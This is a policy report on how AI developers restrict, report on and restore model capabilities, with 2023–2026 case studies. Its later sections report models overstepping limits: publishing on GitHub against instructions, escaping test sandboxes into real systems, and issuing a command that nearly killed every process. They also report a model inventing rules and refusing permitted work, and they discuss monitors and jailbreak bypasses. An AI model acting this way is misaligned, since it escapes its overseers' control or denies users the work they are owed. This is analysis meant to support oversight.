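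The reporting period starts when a developer that has signed the code knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in the incident. The first report has to cover, among other things, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and what the developer has done or intends to do, including any restriction. A root cause analysis can come later, and the developer notes any information it doesn't have yet.

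Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution, and the developer keeps its records for at least five years. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risk. Switching off browsing could arguably count as mitigation, but not if the developer plans to restore it without fixing the cause.

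#### California and New York

California's law covers much less. A critical safety incident must be one of the following:

- theft, alteration or unauthorized use of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

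A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The stalkers' use of browsing is almost certainly not a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour rule wouldn't apply even if a victim were threatened, although other laws may require a warning. Under the EU code, the same misuse could require a report within 15 days if it breached data-protection rules. In both places, a developer that cuts browsing before anyone suffers serious harm may not have to report anything.

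*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. The main difference between the two states' laws is speed. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72-hour period begins when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't extend its deadline by delaying a formal conclusion. California's period begins on "discovering" the incident, a term its law doesn't define.

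Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so developers can give officials technical details that they withhold from the public. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal, run by Cal OES, through which developers submit these reports in California. Chinese rules from 2023, as the Future of Life Institute summarises them, require providers not only to report the incident but also to remove unlawful content promptly, adjust their models where necessary, and report users' misuse.

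### What users lose

O'Brien and colleagues leave open which users would suffer most if a company withdrew a model. The developer's records are a poor guide because they show how many searches failed but not what people needed them for.

When a tool is disabled, some automated processes stop, and someone repairs them or does the work by hand. Others keep running with missing information, which is often worse. For example, a shop's software that searches for competitors' prices every night might receive nothing and record that no prices have changed. Other capability restrictions can be just as disruptive. If a developer shortens the context window, every prompt longer than the new limit fails.

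People who chat with the model directly are more likely to receive outdated answers. The developer should display its own notice beside each answer rather than rely on the model to mention that it couldn't search.

Restricting a tool for all users can hurt defenders more than attackers. A security team may use the model's browsing tool to find the fix for a new software flaw, while skilled attackers like GTG-1002 run their own tools. The restriction also hinders attackers if they depend on the hosted tool.

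Some people also use a model because ordinary websites don't work for them. A blind person may ask it to read a badly designed page, and someone who can't use a mouse may ask it to fill in a benefits form. These users are a small share of traffic, so a developer that looks only at averages will miss them. Saved pages may be enough for reading the news, but they won't help someone who has to submit a form by the next day.

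### What contracts promise

A business customer's right to compensation depends on its contract. O'Brien and colleagues note that a service-level agreement may promise a minimum uptime or a time limit for fixing faults, with refunds or credits if the supplier falls short. These promises can be hard to apply to capability restrictions, because the model keeps answering while one tool is off.

A promise of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. An 80-hour browsing cut exceeds that allowance more than a hundredfold if browsing is a separate service under the contract, but uses none of it if uptime depends only on whether the model replies. Counting failed requests could also miss the cut, because a failed search may not make the request fail.

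O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to state that the developer may make deployment corrections, and to include exceptions to uptime and repair promises for extreme cases. Otherwise, a company might restore a dangerous model early to avoid breaking its contracts. They also want customers with safety-critical uses to be required to maintain a fallback.

Customers have good reason to resist a clause that lets the developer suspend any feature for any reason. The developer could use it in an emergency, but could also use it to drop a feature to save money. A fairer clause would describe the dangers that justify a suspension, require the developer to notify customers as soon as it starts, and require a written explanation if it lasts more than, say, 72 hours.

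Even a good contract mainly protects the companies that sign it. For example, patients who use a clinic's booking app have no agreement with the developer of the AI model it runs on. The developer can require the app's maker to have a backup, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the maker may ignore this requirement or build an inadequate backup.

### Fallbacks and their risks

Fallbacks keep part of the service available. Most of them also leave something for an abuser to use.

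| Fallback | What users keep | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Saved pages | Older web content | Stale answers that look fresh |
| Approved sites | Live access to chosen sites | The sites may contain harmful material or planted commands |
| Read-only browsing | Live reading of any site | It doesn't help when reading does the harm |
| Human approval | All browsing, but slowly | The approver may be careless, or may be the abuser |
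| An older model | Most ordinary functions | It may have the same fault |
| A second supplier | Nearly everything | It may be overloaded or restrict its own model |
| Exemptions for vetted customers | Full service for a few | Attackers may steal their accounts |

Read-only browsing stops a model from submitting forms, but the model can still send information out by putting it in a web address it requests. The site's server receives that address even if it returns an empty page. A read-only mode therefore needs limits on which addresses the model can construct, or a list of approved sites.

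How well human approval works depends on who gives it. Approval by the user can stop a model from taking actions the user didn't want, but it won't stop a user who intends harm, such as a stalker who approves every search for a victim. If the developer's staff approve tool calls instead, reviewing a million a day at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, a full day's work for about 350 people. Staff approval is therefore practical only for rare actions or a small group of customers.

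An older model may format its answers differently and break software that expects the newer format. Switching to a second supplier avoids this problem only if the customer has already tested the switch. Suppliers can also become unavailable at the same time if they rent the same cloud or respond to the same danger. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario about leaked weights, the developer withdraws its model, which leads to emergency meetings about whether other companies should withdraw theirs.

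Exempting critical customers makes sense when outsiders are misusing the model, but when the model itself is unreliable, those customers may have the greatest need to stop using it. Tech Policy Press (2024) suggests temporarily limiting models in critical infrastructure, the opposite of exempting it. O'Brien and colleagues' scenario about hijacked requests shows why, because exempt customers keep receiving wrong answers. Those customers should have ordinary software or human operators to fall back on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that in a few areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, it may be wiser to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

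An exemption can also be narrow. For example, a hospital that needs search but not form-filling could be given only search, for named staff on its own network, at roughly its normal rate of use. These limits reduce what a thief could do with a stolen account.

### A hospital security team without live search

A hospital's computer-security team might receive 120 notices of new software flaws a day. An agent searches the live web to find out whether each flaw has a fix and whether attackers are exploiting it. An analyst needs 5 minutes to check the agent's answer, or 25 minutes to research a notice by hand. The team has 20 hours of staff time a day for this work. These figures are invented.

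| | Staff time needed each day | Notices left over each day |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 10 hours | 0 |
| Browsing off completely | 50 hours | 72 |
| Approved sites that answer 85% of notices | 16 hours | 0 |

With browsing off completely, the team can handle only 48 of the 120 notices that arrive each day, so it has a backlog of 216 after three days. If the agent can browse only an approved list of software makers' sites and public databases of software flaws, it can handle 102 of the 120, which takes 8.5 hours of checking. The other 18 take 7.5 hours by hand.

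The list doesn't have to be that good. The team has 20 hours for 120 notices, or 10 minutes each. If the list answers a share *a* of them, the team keeps up as long as

5*a* + 25(1 − *a*) ≤ 10, which means *a* ≥ 0.75

The calculation assumes that the agent reports when it can't find an answer. If it relies on old training data and wrongly reports that no fix exists, the analyst may approve the mistake in five minutes. The notices that the list doesn't cover may also be the most urgent, because the first report of an attack sometimes appears on a researcher's personal website. Whichever restriction applies, the team should research the severe ones by hand first.

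The approved list is better than a total cut when the misuse involves home addresses, because databases of software flaws don't contain them. If the abusers were using browsing to plan cyberattacks, those databases would give them the information they wanted. In that case, the developer should give the hospital a narrow exemption and cut browsing for everyone else, which is possible only if the developer has already vetted the hospital.

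### Why companies hesitate to restrict

A company that restricts a model can lose revenue, customers and reputation, especially when products built on the model fail. It may also face legal claims if its contracts don't allow the restriction. A competitor that does nothing about a similar danger can gain the customers who leave.

O'Brien and colleagues describe two early cases in which companies quickly withdrew a model. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that customers have built into their businesses.

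They reply that companies can lower many of these costs in advance through clear contracts, substitutes, honest explanations and compensation. Suppose a developer has 100,000 business customers who each pay $500 a month. Crediting them 10% of one month's fee would cost $5 million. If 2% of customers left because a restriction caught them unprepared, the developer would lose $12 million in annual revenue. If agreeing on emergency restrictions beforehand and providing a working fallback halved the departures, it would keep $6 million of that revenue, slightly more than the credits cost. The halving is an assumption, and a long restriction would probably drive away more customers even if they were well prepared.

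Generous refunds are fair to customers, but they make each restriction more expensive, which gives managers another reason to delay it. If the contract excludes refunds, customers bear the losses from a danger they didn't create. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool some of the losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. The pool would need rules on who can join and what it pays for, or companies with poor safeguards would rely on the contributions of more careful ones.

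## What happened when public products were restricted, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each restricted a well-known AI product for all its users at short notice. Microsoft was responding to its model's behaviour, OpenAI and xAI to misuse by customers, and Anthropic to a government order. Companies rarely disclose when they first learned of a problem, so in most of these cases outsiders can only estimate how long the company took to act.

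### Bing's chat caps, February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, to its search engine Bing. When the chatbot was just over a week old, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) described it as moody and prone to emotional replies in long conversations. *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (OnMSFT, 2023) reported that researchers and journalists had also got it to reveal internal information. The model's behaviour therefore led Microsoft to cap chats, although some of these people were deliberately provoking the model.

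On 17 February Microsoft limited all Bing users to 5 chat turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. It did so because very long sessions can confuse the model, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*. After the fifth turn, Bing asked the user to start a new topic with an empty context.

The session cap makes sense because each of a chatbot's replies depends on the conversation so far. One strange reply makes another more likely, and clearing the conversation removes the strange text from the model's input. The daily cap is harder to explain, because ten short sessions shouldn't confuse the model more than one does. It may have been meant to slow down people who were trying to provoke the chatbot. Neither cap could stop anything the model would do within five turns.

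Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure understates how many conversations the five-turn cap affected. If a question and its reply count as two messages, the cap stopped conversations at ten, and Microsoft gave no figure for those that would otherwise have had between 10 and 50.

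Users soon asked for longer chats. Microsoft had introduced the caps on a Friday, and by the following Tuesday it had raised them to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports. In its announcement, reposted in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, Microsoft promised to raise the daily limit to 100 and to stop counting ordinary searches towards it. Microsoft also planned to test a setting that let users choose the chatbot's tone.

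The daily limit rose to 100 turns on 24 February and had reached 120 by 7 March, with 8 turns per session (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*, 2023). The day before, a fault had briefly cut the session limit back to 6, which shows that the software for easing a restriction can also fail. On 8 March the session limit rose to 10, double the original. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, said steady engineering progress had given the company the confidence to go further (Digital Trends, 2023).

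By raising the limit in small steps instead of restoring full use on a single date, Microsoft could see how the model behaved in slightly longer conversations before allowing even longer ones, and could stop if the strange replies came back.

### Browse with Bing, July 2023

OpenAI's restriction of Browse with Bing in July 2023 is the closest real case to the scenario people usually imagine, in which customers misuse web browsing and the developer switches it off for everyone. The feature was in beta for ChatGPT Plus subscribers and worked only with GPT-4.

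Users discovered that they could get the full text of a news article, even a paywalled one, by giving ChatGPT the link and asking for the text. OpenAI disabled the browsing feature on 3 July, a week after adding it to the iPhone app. The company said it wanted to "do right by content owners", according to ZDNET. It didn't say when it had first learned of the trick.

This was mild misuse, since the harm was lost subscription income for publishers. OpenAI could have tried a narrower measure, such as instructing the model not to reproduce full articles or blocking the sites of publishers who complained. It didn't explain why it chose the wider one. But the narrower measures had obvious weaknesses, because users can often get a model to disregard an instruction, and nobody had a complete list of paywalled sites.

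Switching off the whole tool also caused fairly little disruption, because it affected only subscribers, who had signed up for an unfinished feature and kept the rest of ChatGPT. But without browsing, The Hindu reports, ChatGPT had no information from after September 2021, so its information was 22 months out of date. Subscribers who had used it to follow the news had to go back to a search engine.

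OpenAI said it was working to restore the beta "as quickly as possible", which took about twelve weeks. On 27 September 2023 it reopened browsing to paying users, now with direct links to sources. ChatGPT also began to identify itself to the sites it visited and to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should not visit. This in effect let publishers refuse access, though those who didn't know about the file or hadn't updated it got less protection.

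Twelve weeks is a long time for a problem of this size, but it was tolerable because few other products depended on the feature. A company that switched off web search in its API for twelve weeks today would break thousands of other businesses' software, and would face much more pressure to find a partial fix in the first few days.

### Grok's image editing, January 2026

xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X, where users can reply to a photograph and ask Grok to change it. Around the start of 2026, large numbers of them asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results in public. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* puts the number of sexualised images at tens of thousands. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million in 11 days. That would be more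 than 11,000 an hour, so at that rate each day's delay meant over a quarter of a million more images.

The cause was misuse, which the product made very easy. A request as plain as "put her in a bikini" was enough, though Elon Musk, who owns both X and xAI, blamed user requests and occasional "adversarial hacking" of prompts.

X restricted the feature in two stages. In the second week of January it limited image editing to paying users, which left the paying ones free to continue. The following Wednesday, 14 January in the United States, it announced three measures:

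- Nobody could use the Grok account to edit images of real people into revealing clothing. DW reports that this applied to all users, including paying ones.
- Nobody could generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing in places where such images are illegal. LexisNexis quotes X's promise to "geoblock" this, which means blocking users according to their location.
- Only paying users could create or edit any image through the Grok account on X, as TechSpot (2026) reports.

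Only the first of these is global. The second depends on local law and on knowing the user's location, which the user can disguise by routing traffic through another country. The two are easy to confuse, and SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) described the new rule as applying where the images are illegal.

The restriction started before the announcement. The Telegraph found on the Tuesday that Grok was censoring its answers to such prompts. But tests by The Verge, reposted by TechYes, found that on Wednesday evening reporters could still use a free account in the separate Grok app to make revealing images of a person. The Guardian also found that the app still allowed such images. The Washington Times (2026) mentions several reports that the block wasn't yet working.

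X's own statement shows the source of this gap. The company promised to stop "the Grok account" from editing the images, but that account is only one surface. People who lost image editing on X because they had no subscription could continue for free in the app. Trying the forbidden request on each surface in a drill would have revealed this in minutes.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and urged xAI to act immediately, and several countries blocked the chatbot or began their own inquiries. Despite this pressure, X set the terms of the restriction itself, unlike Anthropic five months later.

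Free users on X lost all image generation through the Grok account, including harmless images such as landscapes. Paying users lost some legitimate edits, such as a clothing shop changing the swimsuit in a photograph of a model who had consented. These losses are small compared with the harm to people whose photographs were edited without their consent. X set no date for lifting the block, and there is no obvious reason to lift it, because most uses of the forbidden edit would be harmful.

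### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Unlike the other restrictions, Anthropic's suspension of two entire models resulted from a government order. It is the best-documented case because both the company and the government put their positions in writing.

#### What the government ordered

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. The rule applied worldwide "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

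News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. News Times says he gave no basis for them, while Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited a risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or similar countries using the models. Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), helps to reconcile the two reports. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation that allows the department to require licences when there is an unacceptable risk of this kind. He therefore named a type of danger without giving the facts that made it likely. Anthropic complained that the only evidence it had received of a way round Fable 5's safeguards was verbal.

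Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House first. He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't need to. Without their review, the order could be issued quickly, but fewer people had a chance to point out that it would shut the models down for Americans too.

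#### Why both models went off completely

Lutnick did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Restricting capabilities wouldn't have satisfied the order, which applied regardless of what people used the models for. Even with every cybersecurity function disabled, letting a Canadian use Fable 5 to translate a letter would have broken the order.

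A differently written order could have left most of the service running. Mayer Brown suggests that the government may have been worried mainly about the models' ability to produce cyberattacks. If so, it could have told Anthropic to block cybersecurity work for everyone. Fable 5 already had classifiers to detect such requests, and the company could have lowered their thresholds over the weekend while it trained a better filter. Security teams would have been unable to use the model for a lot of harmless work, but people writing essays or making spreadsheets would have noticed little. The bypass Amazon found might still have worked for a few days, but that would matter much less if Anthropic was right that older models could do the same things.

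The order's legal basis was uncertain. Dawn cites an expert who said the department had never used this power before. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to it. Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) called the action a significant new use of the law. Anthropic still complied the same day. Most companies threatened with criminal penalties would probably comply first and argue later, so weak legal authority may not delay a restriction much.

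#### What customers did meanwhile

Customers could switch to one of Anthropic's older models, such as Opus 4.8. The number who did so, or who went to a competitor, isn't public. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have it struck down.

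Defenders lost access along with everyone else. Mythos 5 was meant for invited organisations that protect important software. Fortune (2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had Mythos access through the invitation programme earlier in June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allied countries whose cyber capabilities suffered when access was lost.

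The timing was lucky for ordinary customers. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so not many businesses could have rebuilt their products around it, and most could still use the model they had used the week before. The same order against a year-old model would have done far more damage.

Some effects of the suspension continued after it ended. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed to control access to their AI tools by nationality. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) argues that the suspension gave foreign governments a concrete reason to doubt American suppliers, since even an allied institution could lose access overnight. A customer who responds by keeping a second supplier from another country will still be paying that supplier long after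 the model has returned.

#### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and a person close to the company told reporters that the two sides were in contact almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, and their foreign employees, from the licence rule for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed switched off.

Mythos 5 was brought back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government was worried about who would get the models. Mythos 5 had a short list of known users, while Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account. In other emergencies, a developer that already knows its critical customers can probably restore their access earlier, provided that the danger comes from unknown users and not from the model.

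Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services the next day, while the company was still restoring it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 was available at first only to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its remaining US partners and its foreign partners.

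Fable 5 returned with the stricter classifier that Anthropic had trained on the Amazon bypass. Anthropic also set up a programme for outside researchers to report suspected jailbreaks, and a team to watch the most important reporting channels around the clock. It promised the government early access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests.

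It is unclear which of these changes ended the ban. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that good, a better classifier doesn't fully explain why the government lifted the ban. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick praised Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, so these promises may have mattered as much as the classifier. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation on 30 June, in which he refers to the risks "now presented" by the models but doesn't say what had changed.

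Anthropic also proposed a way to avoid the next dispute. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little skill and effort an attack with it requires
- how easily other people can find it

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids, Anthropic would start adding temporary defences as soon as it confirmed the severity. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests were right. An agreed scale would have given the company and the government something definite to argue about on 12 June. They might still have disagreed, since officials may care more than a company does about a small chance of a foreign army getting a powerful model.

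### Newer restrictions, October to December 2026

In late 2026, AI laboratories placed broader new restrictions on their own training and tests than on their public products. For example, Deutschlandfunk's *Nach Hacks* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had decided to train its top models without internet access.

At the end of October, OpenAI announced tighter rules on weapons and past mass attacks in response to misuse. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. If the report includes how many harmless requests the rules blocked, it will provide the kind of figure that Anthropic did not provide for Fable 5.

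Like the Grok block, OpenAI's account suspensions over requests for child sexual abuse material, from November, don't apply everywhere. The exceptions listed by Business Today include business and education accounts, voice mode, the desktop apps and the programming tool Codex, though OpenAI may well have other protections there. Publishing such a list is honest towards customers, but it also shows abusers where to try.

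Security filters caused the clearest complaints from innocent users. Programmers who take apart the software in their own devices said Anthropic's Claude Code had refused to help them, and one said OpenAI had banned his account after he used Codex to study Samsung televisions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* quotes an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, who called the blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing them. These are individual reports, so they don't show how common the problem is.

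Matt Brown, a security consultant affected by the filters, said they were pushing him towards his own hardware and other models. He used GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, to find hidden commands in a gas monitor attached to his propane tank. Legitimate users like Brown move to other models too, although discussions of displacement usually concern abusers. When legitimate users leave, the developer loses customers whose work makes devices safer.

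#### A limit that users couldn't see

Another dispute concerned a hidden restriction on Fable 5. For the first two days after launch, Anthropic weakened the model's help with building advanced language models, such as designing the computing systems that train them. Users saw no warning and got no substitute model. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the possible methods included rewriting prompts and steering the model's internal calculations. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. It abandoned the practice on 10 June, and blocked requests now produce a visible message.

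This limit was set at launch and was not a deployment correction, but what followed is relevant to any developer considering a quiet restriction. In November, users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work after the model left tasks unfinished. Edwin Arbus, a company representative, denied this and blamed excessive caution. He said that during long tasks the model makes up strict rules and then refuses to do things it is allowed to do. He also admitted that the hidden limits in June had been a mistake.

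Anthropic's own tests partly support his explanation. In one, Mythos 5.2 stopped work on open-ended research problems without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. But a user whose task has failed can't tell a fault from a secret restriction, and a company that has used secret restrictions before will find it harder to convince anyone it isn't using them again. The hidden limits lasted two days and affected very few requests, but Anthropic was still answering questions about them more than five months later.

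### Comparing the cases

The delays below start from different events, because the companies didn't publish when they first knew of each problem.

| Case | Cause | What the company cut | Delay before the cut | Known gap | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 2023 | Model behaviour | Long chats, for everyone | Just over a week from launch | Users could start new sessions | Eased after 4 days; session limit doubled after 19 |
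| Browse with Bing, 2023 | Misuse | Browsing, for all subscribers | A week from the iPhone launch | None reported | About 12 weeks |
| Grok, 2026 | Misuse | Edits of real people into revealing clothing, for everyone on X | About two weeks from the surge in images | The separate Grok app | No end date |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Government order | The whole model, for everyone | The same day as the order | Other models had the disputed ability | 19 days |
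| Mythos 5, 2026 | Government order | The whole model, for all invited users | The same day as the order | Other models had the disputed ability | 14 days for listed organisations, longer for the rest |

Anthropic acted fastest, probably because the government had already made the decision and the company only had to carry it out. The other three took a week or more to notice a problem, judge how serious it was and choose a response. This fits the earlier point that developers take longer to decide than to switch things off, although the starting times are too vague for a proper comparison.

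OpenAI's restriction was the narrowest, covering one tool, yet it lasted twelve weeks, more than four times as long as Anthropic kept Fable 5 off. This is only one case, but it suggests that companies may feel less urgency about restoring a feature than a whole product. If so, capability restrictions will tend to drag on unless someone sets an end date.

OpenAI's Browse with Bing is also the only case here of a company switching off a tool, and it was a beta feature that few other businesses relied on. None of these cases shows what would happen if a developer cut off web search for all its API customers, including hospitals, while agents were in the middle of tasks. Moving from Fable 5 to an older model was probably easier than that would be, because the older model had the same kinds of tools.

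These cases are well known because they involved something that attracted reporters, such as a chatbot behaving strangely, a scandal over sexual images, or a dispute with the government. A developer that quietly slows its API for an hour to stop a fraud probably won't be reported on. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes other AI features that companies withdrew within days of launch, so restrictions of some sort are more common than the table suggests.

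This kind of selection can badly distort a count of failures. Suppose that 20% of restrictions leave an obvious gap, and that reporters cover 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Of every 100 restrictions, the press would report 18 with a gap and 8 without, so 69% of the published cases would have a gap. The Grok block is good evidence that a company can forget a surface, but very weak evidence of how often this happens.

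## Restoring access after a restriction: the laboratories' own models in 2026

Once the immediate danger passes, a developer must choose whether to restore everything at once, restore it in stages, keep a narrower version, or leave the capability off for good. Companies seldom explain this choice for a public product. For instance, it is still unclear what persuaded the US government to let Fable 5 return.

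In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were more open about restrictions on their own use of their models in internal work, training and tests. In each case, they imposed the restrictions because models had got around limits on their tools or gone further than their instructions allowed, not because customers had misused them.

| Case | What the company cut | Condition for return | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
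| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | Internal use of one long-running model | New safeguards that worked when staff replayed earlier failures | Limited internal use |
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Cyber evaluations | Stronger isolation and live monitoring | Internal and external evaluations, by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A confirmed repair and further attack tests | Training and internal use on 1 October, but not the model involved |
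| Anthropic, 9 October | Live internet access in all internal evaluations | Safeguards that reliably catch the reported behaviour | No return announced by mid-October |

Much of this also applies to a public tool. The developer still needs a condition for lifting the restriction, a way to test whether that condition has been met, and a way to restrict the tool again. The main difference is that customers who misuse a tool want to defeat the restriction. They can read the announcement, wait for browsing to return and try a new method. The developer also can't read customers' conversations as freely as the records of its own tests. It should therefore require stronger evidence before restoring public access, even though customers will be pressing it to hurry.

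### A long-running model under closer watch

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

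OpenAI paused internal use of the model after several incidents. It had quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen the method, a better way to train a small language model. Six later record-setting entries in a public competition cite it. This did no obvious harm, but pausing a model doesn't undo the spread of what it has already released.

Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and made it easier for staff to see what a running session had done. The largest change was a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to a result nobody would have approved.

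When the monitor detects a possible problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. This is sensible when the user is an employee whose model has misbehaved. It wouldn't stop a stalker using the public product, who would approve every search, so the developer has to decide in cases of customer misuse.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It gave no numbers, but said the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and judged every miss to be of low severity. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. A developer should grade a miss like this by what would have happened if the command had worked.

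OpenAI then restored limited access. On 20 July, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately strict and has kept adjusting it to reduce needless interruptions. Starting strict and adjusting later is a good approach for a public tool too, because the developer can study false alarms while it still has the danger under control.

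Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI blog thezvi, complained that OpenAI seems to have accepted that its models will try to escape their restricted environments. If he is right, restoring access depends heavily on a monitor whose detection rate OpenAI hasn't published.

### Restoring tests before explaining the failure

Anthropic began reviewing records of its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It found signs that Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all such evaluations that day. The next day, it identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems from an outside company's test environment, which should not have had an internet connection. It is easier to stop work before confirming an incident when no customer depends on that work.

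Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes the company made before it resumed internal cyber evaluations. The company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the settings of the test environment. It added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and scanned recent records for other escapes.

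Anthropic asked outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and testers check this before every evaluation.
- The model itself first looks for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision.
- Testers confirm that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to finish it.
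- The prompt states what the model may and may not do.
- A live monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model breaks those limits.

External evaluations had resumed by 31 August, less than six weeks after they stopped. By then Anthropic had stronger containment but only a preliminary explanation of the models' behaviour. It thought the models had persisted in believing that their surroundings were simulated, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It was still investigating how far they had realised that the systems were real.

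There is a reasonable case for restoring tests at that point. Developers use cyber evaluations to learn what a new model can do, so a long pause leaves them less prepared for the next danger. In August, OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved paused projects into more secure environments.

The case for restoring access is weaker when the developer doesn't yet know about all the failures. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic's first scan covered roughly 141,000 records but missed a separate batch. A wider scan found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic disclosed it in September, after external evaluations had resumed. A developer can't always wait for a complete search, but it should be ready to restrict the model again if the search finds a failure that the new safeguards wouldn't have caught.

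#### Clearing one item at a time

Anthropic resumed training more selectively. For several weeks, it paused higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Most training then resumed, but some environments stayed off until a person could review them, and others until Anthropic had an updated classifier.

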